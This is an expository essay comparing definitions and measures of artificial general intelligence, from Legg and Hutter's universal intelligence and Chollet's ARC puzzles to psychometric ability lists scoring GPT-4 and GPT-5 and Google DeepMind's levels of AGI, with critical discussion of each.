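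Leike and Hutter call the languages behind these priors "unnatural". To exclude them, a defender of the measure would need to define what makes a language natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory definition. One proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard language, but it doesn't settle which language should be the standard. Hutter, who helped to invent the measure, concludes with Leike that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

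Another difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop running. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although no set of statistical checks can prove that a given sequence has none. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest trying an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described it as "not straightforward".

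### Skill-acquisition efficiency

An agent could also score well without learning anything. Leike and Hutter point out that it could store AIXI's first moves in a table and repeat them. With a long enough table, its score would come as close to AIXI's as you like. This is not a problem for Legg and Hutter, who judge an agent only by how well it performs, but by Byrnes's account such an agent has not worked anything out.

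Chollet's definition excludes agents like this. He treats skill as a product of intelligence, but argues that developers can also produce it by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. His example of the second method is OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters out of more than 100. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found strategies that reliably defeated it. In the extreme case, a program could store a good response to each of a vast number of situations and look up the nearest match. With unlimited data from any one video game, it could master that game but would be unable to play a different one.

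Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task contributes roughly this much to the score:

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the tasks in a chosen **scope**, and over the different courses of training a system might receive. **Value** is how much the evaluator cares about the task. **Priors** measure how much of the task's solution the system contains at the start. **Experience** is the relevant information the system receives in training, counting only what is new to it, so a repeated lesson counts only if the system has not yet learned it.

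**Generalization difficulty** measures how much of the solution the system cannot get from its starting knowledge or from a program that merely does well in training. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The shortest program that fits the training data may therefore leave out information needed for new cases.

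For example, two hypothetical systems might both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with value 1 and generalization difficulty 0.5. If the first needs experience of 0.4, it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 1.9, it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25, so by this measure it is a quarter as intelligent on this task, although it performs equally well. A third system that started with the whole solution would score zero, because the task would pose no generalization difficulty for it.

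Chollet's formula precisely defines the comparison that Byrnes's definition left open, but it cannot be calculated exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A language model and a person don't start with similar knowledge, because the model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

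Legg and Hutter had already objected to putting efficiency into a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. That is a good objection to counting brain size or computing power, but Chollet's main formula counts information. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a broader doubt. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all we mean by the word. The formula also produces some odd results. A mathematician who learns a new theorem quickly because of decades of study scores lower than a novice who learns it just as quickly. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare learning abilities, but someone who wants to know what a system could do next year would also need to consider what it has already learned.

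### What the ARC puzzles were built to test

Chollet could not calculate his formula, so he designed a test that controls its terms. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must draw the second from scratch, choosing its height and width. Only a perfect answer counts, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

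To control for priors, the puzzles rely only on knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with. This includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles avoid words and even arrows, because people have to learn what those mean. To control for experience, each puzzle provides only a handful of examples and is hard to generate in bulk. To make generalization necessary, every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

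These controls worked only in part. According to Aguilera Briones, developers defeated the first version by using much more computing power, and a second version was then designed to resist that approach. A score alone also does not show efficiency, which Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

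*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) includes efficiency in the score. It replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments that the system has never seen, and counts how many moves the system needs to solve each one. A system beats the test if it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over the private environments. This makes people and machines easy to compare, since moves are counted the same way for both. But this count reduces data, time, computing power and risk to a single number, and a machine that calculates for hours before each move loses no points for it.

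Aguilera Briones also warns that this approach may define AGI too narrowly, because it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet's own requirements suggest a way to check, since he says a good test should come with evidence that success on it predicts success on a range of real tasks. Without that evidence, a high ARC score shows that a system learns unfamiliar puzzles efficiently, but not whether it would learn an unfamiliar job as efficiently.

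### Bennett's alternative

In *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) argues that both formulas mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. A program's success also depends on its hardware and its environment, including the people who judge the result, so changing either can make the same code fail. He calls the mistake "computational dualism" because he thinks AI researchers have given the computer the role that Descartes gave the pineal gland, where he believed the separate mind and body met.

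To solve this, he treats software, hardware and environment as one system and, building on Wang's definition, defines intelligence as that system's ability to adapt with limited resources. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some more. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, who can plan useful experiments, learn cause and effect from them, and balance exploring against using what is already known.

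The rule for comparing systems uses no weights, so the choice of language cannot reverse its results as it did in the toy case. But the rule often cannot rank two systems. A child and a pocket calculator can each do things the other cannot, so neither counts as more adaptable. The same is true of a person and any AI that can do some things the person cannot but fails at others the person can do. If the rule is taken literally, a machine that surpassed scientists at every task but one would also not count as AGI. Byrnes's account explicitly allows such exceptions.

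### Whether humans are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that humans are a good model of generality, as comparisons with a human scientist assume. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, and that people overlook everything else because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

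Chollet had already collected similar evidence. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map because they can rely on their sense of space, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three, and cannot do it in four. He compares the mind to the body, which evolved on the savanna and can still climb Everest and swim the Channel, but would not survive on most planets. He calls both general "in a limited sense".

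Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about real people, but this does not show that the word "general" is wrong, since a general hospital does not treat every disease of every species either. Chollet agrees with them about what people can and cannot do, so he and they disagree mostly about whether a limited kind of generality should be called general. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it describes the goal of a whole field, because researchers who think humans are general may aim no higher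 than imitating them.

Their other argument relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no method of learning or searching does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, each equally likely. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system able to do anything computable is not feasible. Chollet points out that the problems we meet are not a uniform sample of all possible ones, since the laws of physics give them a common structure. Legg and Hutter's formula does not treat problems as equally likely either, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. AIXI is still not feasible, because no computer can run it.

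Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They think the best systems will specialize, and that people should use different AIs for predicting how proteins fold and for doing laundry.

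The proposal is closer to the short accounts of AGI than its name suggests, because it is also about learning what one does not yet know. Byrnes's protein case is compatible with specialization too, since his general AI downloads or builds a specialist program when it needs one. But speed alone is a weaker measure than Chollet's formula, because it does not distinguish a system that picks up a task quickly by learning well from one whose training already covered something very similar. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so someone has to decide which tasks count.

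Alison Gopnik's objection, mentioned earlier, applies even to definitions that consider only human tasks. If some mental abilities work against others, a single measure of intelligence is a problem for those definitions too. An example from Legg and Hutter shows how such a conflict affects a single score. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936, so which agent counts as more intelligent depends on the number of rounds. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by capping the total reward in each environment. How much early rewards count then depends on how each environment distributes its rewards, and the final score doesn't show this weighting.

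### What the relativity theorems prove

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that generality is never absolute. In this framework, an agent is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. It must also satisfy nine axioms, which require it, among other things, to succeed at most tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills, and cope with small changes.

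Majumdar's central theorem is that an agent can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail to under another. To prove it, Majumdar picks a task the agent does well and one it does badly, then compares a distribution containing only the first with a distribution containing only the second. The conclusion holds, but people who talk about AGI don't usually mean skill at a single task, and the proof does not show that whether an agent counts as an AGI would change between two broad, realistic mixtures of tasks.

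A further theorem is supposed to show that an "arbitrarily small" change in the distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI. The proof adds tasks that the agent fails, and it works only if the added share is larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 10 percent of tasks, an agent that succeeds at everything remains an AGI until it fails more than 10 percent of its tasks. An agent already near the limit could lose its status after a smaller change, as with any pass mark. The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, since its last step is valid only if the definition allows no failures.

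Majumdar also argues that no program can reliably certify AGI, and hence that an AI cannot certify itself. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem is about programs that may run for ever, whereas the agents here have fixed budgets. With a finite set of tasks, an examiner could in principle run each agent until its budget ran out and check the results, so the theorem does not seem to apply as it stands. Even if it did, it would only rule out a checker that was right about every possible agent. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is correct, even though no program can find every bug in all software.

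These results do not refute definitions that compare AI with people. Majumdar's formal conclusion applies to claims that specify neither a distribution of tasks nor a limited class of distributions. A definition that specifies its tasks, scoring and human comparison group can meet the framework's requirements. Legg and Hutter's weights are a distribution over environments, and Chollet's scope and task values serve the same purpose.

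Majumdar offers two arguments, but no theorem, against "human-level intelligence". The first is that people differ too much to provide a baseline. This is a fair criticism of loosely worded definitions, but specifying a sample of adults would meet it. The second is that human competence is itself limited to a narrow range of tasks, which is not an objection to a definition that requires only the human range. Majumdar also calls it a category error to predict a date for AGI without specifying the tasks and how to score them. A capability list is one way to specify both.

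## A list from psychometrics: ten abilities and a single score

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, specifies both the tasks and the scoring, and takes most of them from tests that psychologists give to people. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the list. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Versatility means breadth across abilities, and proficiency means skill in each one.

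The definition leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure a mind rather than its limbs and sensors. Some other lists, such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, include bodily skill. The definition also leaves out the specialized know-how that employers pay for, so the score is not meant to predict how much work a system could take over.

### Where the ten abilities come from

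The theory is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities named after three psychologists. They and others built it up over decades with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many test scores. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give a large group of people many different tests.
2. Calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate.
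3. Look for clusters. People with large vocabularies also tend to know many general facts, for instance, and if those two tests correlate more closely with each other than with puzzles about rotating shapes, they probably draw on a common ability.
4. Repeat the analysis on the abilities, since these correlate with one another too.

The result is a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction or scanning a picture for a target. Above them are broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and at the top is general intelligence, or *g*. Charles Spearman proposed *g* in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. As Krakauer recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), John Carroll established the full hierarchy in 1993 by surveying the factor-analytic studies that had accumulated since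 1904. Around 2000, publishers revised almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests along CHC lines.

Hendrycks and colleagues take ten abilities from the middle of the hierarchy and give each 10 percent of the total score, rather than trying to measure *g*. Some of these abilities match CHC's only loosely. Their "speed", for example, combines the theory's processing speed with its reaction speed.

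### How a system earns its points

Each ability divides into smaller items, many of them worth one or two points out of 100. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- **Induction (4 points).** The system solves Raven's matrices, patterns of shapes with one piece missing. It gets nothing if it does worse than the median person, 1 point if it is above the median, and 2 if it reaches the 90th percentile. It can earn these points once for puzzles described in words and again for the same kind of puzzle in pictures.
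- **Short sequence recall (1 point).** The system reads something short, such as a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it has to reproduce the text exactly, in a new session and without external tools.
- **Avoiding hallucination (4 points).** One sample question asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought one. To earn the points, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet.

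The list defines tasks without tying them to particular datasets. Where a benchmark exists, a good result on it usually counts as necessary or sufficient evidence. Graders should rephrase questions in case the system has memorized the answers. Anyone can test a model by hand and publish a score. Not relying on fixed datasets should help the definition outlast the benchmarks it mentions, but it also makes the score less exact, since two careful graders could give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some items are more precise than others and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

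They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, as follows. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to changed rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most visual items |
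| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination, some fluency items |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, mazes, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, the sounds within words |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which came out about two years earlier. More than half the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, while the scores for speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not improve. The paper predicted that hallucination and continual learning would be among the main remaining barriers, and described a score of 100% within a year as unlikely.

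In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores for only these two models, but there is some indirect evidence about newer ones. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which is tested with a card-sorting game. The player has to infer the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and notice when the rule changes without warning. *A Definition of AGI* describes this test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, and took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Such a model would very probably pass the card-sorting test, but that would add only one point to its score. The puzzles also give little evidence about long-term memory, such as whether the model could remember a limerick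 two days later.

### What zero and 100 percent mean

A zero in the table does not always mean that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but a system earns the two points there only by scoring above 80 percent on each of five separate benchmarks. One that got 79 percent on the test of reading clocks and full marks on the other four would also score zero. Perception is worth 2 points to a system proficient at one of its five tasks and 4 points to a system proficient at all five, so mastering the second, third and fourth tasks adds nothing. For memory storage, by contrast, GPT-5 scored zero because it failed every item, as a new session started with no trace of the previous one.

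A score of 100% is also stricter than the definition it is supposed to make exact, because most well-educated adults would not reach it. Full marks for induction require a result at the 90th percentile, which rules out about nine in ten of the people used for comparison. A perfect score also requires competition-level algebra and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone with a college degree. The complaint about definitions that exclude most humans therefore applies here, and more directly than it does to Byrnes, who never required an AI to match his example of a star chief executive. One remedy would be to give the whole test to a sample of educated adults and set the threshold at their typical result on each ability.

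Despite the equal weights, the score also depends heavily on the senses. Seeing and hearing are worth 20 points as abilities in their own right, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory and 2 of the points for induction also require pictures or sound. A system that handled only text could therefore score at most 70%, however well it reasoned. A blind professor could not reach 90%, though nobody would doubt the professor's general intelligence. Much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 in the table comes from being able to see and hear at all.

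### One total or the weakest ability

*A Definition of AGI* warns that its own total "could be misleading". A system could total 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage, and the resulting amnesia would severely limit what it could do. The paper recommends publishing the scores for all ten abilities along with the total. It also compares intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which is limited by the engine's weakest parts. That comparison is an argument against adding up the scores, because an engine with nine of its ten essential parts perfect and no fuel pump would not deliver 90 percent of its power.

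Two stricter ways to combine the scores are the minimum, which counts only the weakest ability, and the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores and is therefore zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by either rule, even though GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and much better on several. Neither rule is therefore much use for tracking progress.

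Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. The starting point is a formula that includes all these averages as special cases:

AGI_p = ( (1/n) · Σ s_i^p )^(1/p)

Here *s_i* is the score on ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Take a system with two abilities, on which it scores 90 and 10. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 50. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, 30. With *p* = −1 it gives 18, known as the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further the result approaches the minimum, 10. Fourati does not choose one value and instead averages the results for every *p* between −1 and 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the total in the table.)

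Zeros are a problem for this formula too, so Fourati replaces each one with one ten-thousandth of a percent. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16%, but that result reflects the choice of replacement value more than GPT-5's abilities. A tenth of a percent would give 31%, and a value a million times smaller than Fourati's would give 4%. The final score of 24% is less sensitive to this choice because it averages over the whole range.

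As support, Fourati observes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to the 6% it scored on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason to expect it to equal a summary of ten abilities. A slightly easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average.

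A few small changes to GPT-5's published scores show what each rule rewards:

| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 if it also passed short sequence recall | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-5 with storage and retrieval counted as one ability | 61% | 54% | 20% |
| A system perfect at everything except storage | 90% | 0% | 0% |

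The second row shows what GPT-5 would score if it could repeat a phone number after two days. The ordinary average hardly changes, which seems about right for such a small improvement, but the geometric mean rises from 0% to 49%. The third row keeps GPT-5's actual abilities but counts storing and retrieving memories as one ability, with the same weight as each of the other eight, and the geometric mean rises to 54%. Strict rules are therefore only as trustworthy as the division into abilities. A model scores zero if the list treats something it cannot do as a separate ability, but not if the list groups that failure with a success.

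Another way to score a list is to count passes. AGI Society describes a list of ten very different tasks that Gary Marcus drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A system could fail two tasks completely and still reach that threshold, but it would get no credit for nearly succeeding at a task, so the rule is better for settling a bet than for tracking progress.

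The choice of rule greatly affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not which systems count as AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability scores 100% under the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum. GPT-5 earned 57% of the available points, but that doesn't mean it is 57% of the way to AGI. The remaining points may be much harder to earn than the first ones, or a single advance in memory might bring many of them at once.

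### Long inputs, search tools and written reasoning

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. Their main example is using the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, to make up for a lack of long-term memory. Developers put an entire codebase or the record of earlier conversations into this window. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stops working for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

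Their second example is internet search, which makes up for a model's unreliable memory of facts. They argue that search hides two weaknesses: the model cannot dependably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. They warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is coming.

The testing rules apply this view unevenly. Graders turn off external tools for the tests of common sense, long-term memory storage and hallucination, but leave search on for questions about current affairs, such as who the president is. GPT-5 was tested in "Auto" mode, which lets it reason in writing before it answers. Long reasoning lowers its score only in the speed tests.

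It is hard to find a principle behind these rules. When a model writes out its reasoning, it uses its strength in writing to make up for its inability to solve a hard problem in one step, which also looks like a contortion by the paper's definition. The difference between outside information and the model's own work doesn't seem to explain the rules. Search brings in outside information and written reasoning is the model's own work, but so are a model's notes on last week's conversation, which the memory tests appear to rule out. Cost doesn't explain the rules either, since written reasoning can be very expensive.

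Whether a test should allow aids such as notes depends on its purpose. A psychologist measuring your memory will take away your diary, but a friend who wants to know whether you will turn up on Thursday does not care whether you remembered or looked it up. The paper's rules are reasonable for finding out which component of a system is weak. But its definition of AGI compares a system with a well-educated adult, and well-educated adults keep diaries. For that comparison, it would be better to allow notes and make the test long enough to expose their limits. If workarounds fail over weeks, as the paper claims, a system that relies on them will fail a test of that length without any ban. If it passes, a ban would have hidden something the system can do.

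GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can depend on such a choice. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that, according to AGI Society, preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Which score to accept depends on the same kind of question, whether the second harness supplied an artificial memory or merely stopped discarding a real one. A score of this kind describes a model together with its harness, so it means little unless the grader reports both.

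### Whether the tests reveal the same abilities in a machine

Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of words because those who do well also tend to remember faces, stories and appointments, so a few minutes of testing is enough to learn about a much wider range of behaviour. We can't assume the same holds for a machine. A machine that saved every conversation to a file could reproduce a limerick perfectly after a year and still forget, unless reminded, that you want your emails signed in a certain way.

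The same question can test different things in a child and in a language model. One item asks how many times the letter "t" appears in "tennessee". A child who cannot answer probably has trouble with letters, and no child with that trouble could write a good essay. GPT-4 could write one, yet it got no points for this kind of item. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the failure to its difficulty with tokens, which it receives instead of separate letters. The mistake is therefore evidence of how GPT-4 takes in text, and very weak evidence about its literacy.

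A high score can also mislead. A top mark in an American high-school chemistry exam counts as sufficient evidence that a model knows chemistry, provided it has not memorized the answers. In a student, the same mark also suggests diligence, an ability to learn from a teacher, and some chance of doing well in a laboratory. A model trained on thousands of chemistry textbooks may have the knowledge without these other qualities.

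Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate parts of this objection. They note that reasoning tests predict people's results on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they treat these tests as direct measures of abstract reasoning and not as a guide to overall intelligence. They also admit that people and machines draw pictures by different processes, and count drawing only as a measurable stand-in for imagination. Testing each ability in several ways gives some protection too. Long-term memory storage, for example, covers linking names to faces, following a user's preferences unprompted, remembering the gist of a film and reproducing a text exactly. The machine with the file might reproduce the text but fail to follow the user's preferences.

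This is a good answer for the tested tasks, because a system that can do everything on the list can do a great deal, whatever goes on inside it. The answer is less convincing for tasks that are not on the list, which matter most for a definition of *general* intelligence. The paper describes its list as a test of the "underlying" abilities that people have, which implies that a system with full marks could handle new tasks drawing on the same abilities. A century of correlations supports that inference for people. For machines, researchers would need evidence that a higher score predicts success at real tasks outside the test, as Chollet asks of any good test.

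### Whether machine abilities divide the same way

The ten categories may also be incomplete, because factor analysis describes how people differ and cannot detect anything that they all share. If you studied running speed in adults who all had two legs, you might find that muscle, lung capacity and training explained the differences between them. A list of requirements for a running machine based on those results would leave out the most important one, having legs. CHC theory could similarly omit abilities so universal in people that psychologists have had no reason to test for them. A factor analysis of machines would have the reverse problem, because it would miss any ability that they all lacked. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a factor analysis of models that all scored zero would not reveal that this ability existed.

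Psychologists also disagree about whether the factors correspond to anything in the mind. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of Spearman's correlations that did not require general intelligence. If the mind contains many small, unrelated processes, and each test score adds up the results of a random half of them, then any two tests will have about half of their processes in common, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. In a set of ten such tests, a single factor would account for 55 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical range in real people, so the usual evidence for *g* also fits a mind without general intelligence. Broad abilities may likewise be convenient summaries of many overlapping processes. *A Definition of AGI* treats these abilities as working parts in its engine comparison and leaves the debate over CHC to other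 scholars.

Krakauer tried the psychologists' method on machines, treating 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Spearman's pattern appeared again among the eight benchmarks with enough data, where all 28 pairs correlated positively, at 0.82 on average. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, code and science, a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66 percent. Taken literally, these results mean that language models have more general intelligence, in Spearman's sense, than people do.

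Krakauer gives several good reasons not to take them literally. The people in a psychologist's study are roughly a random sample, while each new model is an attempt to improve on the last. Newer models tend to do better than older ones on every test, which is enough to make all the scores rise together. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but they are not one ability. Models also learn from much the same text, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled accumulated knowledge, and they found little evidence of the ability to reason about new problems.

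The pattern may be changing. Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 percent among seven released in the following months, and 64 percent among four released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated models good at searching for a solution from models good at recalling one, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, and scores clustered near the maximum correlate less strongly regardless of the models' abilities.

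None of this work tests whether machine abilities fall into CHC's ten groups, because the benchmarks include nothing on hearing, speed or remembering from one day to the next. Such a test would require measuring all ten abilities in many models from the same period. Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the uncertainty by weighting the ten abilities equally, which they describe as agnosticism about which ones matter most in AI. That agnosticism covers only the importance of the categories, which still come from research on people. The merged-memory row in the table above shows how much the choice of categories can affect a score.

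The best defence of the list is that it describes human abilities. If AGI means matching an educated adult, the list has to cover what educated adults can do, whether or not a machine's abilities fall into the same groups. CHC theory is a sensible guide because it rests on decades of research into human abilities. It gives less support to the claim that a low score identifies a faulty component in a machine, or that fixing the component would improve every ability that depends on it in people. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics but only 4 points out of 10 for working memory, a combination that would be surprising in a person.

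## Google DeepMind's levels and ability profiles

Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, but they did not give their whole test to a sample of adults. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to define AGI by where a system would rank among real people. In 2023 they proposed a grid of levels, and in 2026 they proposed a way to measure each of ten abilities in both machines and people.

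### Levels of performance, narrow or general

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and resemblance to the brain are irrelevant. It should require both breadth and competence. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should require a demonstration of ability but not deployment, because laws or customs may keep a capable system out of use. It should be tested with tasks like those people value in real life, even if these are harder to score. It should also define stages of progress towards AGI, as well as the endpoint.

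The second principle conflicts with the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is broad but not competent enough. Their grid therefore rates breadth and competence separately.

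| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
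| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most mental tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they were at level 1 overall. Those ratings are now out of date; by 2025, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics on the psychometric list.

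The standards are stricter than they look because they compare a system with "skilled adults", a group that changes with the task. When the task is writing English, only people who are literate and fluent in English count. If the tasks are everyday ones such as holding a conversation, nearly every adult is skilled and an ordinary person is about average. But if the tasks include reading X-rays, drafting contracts and translating Icelandic, a "competent" AGI would have to match the median radiologist, lawyer and translator. No human could do that, and most people would rank as "emerging".

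Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks, so we can't tell from the grid which of these readings is right. They expected an AGI to pass a very high share of the tasks at its level, though probably not all, since people aren't consistent at everything either. Testers can show that a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Showing that a system qualifies takes longer, because it has to keep passing new tasks until testers find only failures too unusual to matter in practice.

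### Breadth as a matter of degree

The grid has five grades of performance for AI but only two of breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can forecast an AI agent's effects without knowing how general it is. Their own scale has six levels, based on what a system can do: nothing (G.0), a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several domains that need different abilities (G.3), most human domains (G.4) and every human mental task (G.5). They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

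The objection is sound, but their scale has gaps too. It gives two chatbots of very different ability the same grade, and G.4 covers everything between a bare majority of domains and all of them. It also lacks the percentile standards that make the 2023 grid exact.

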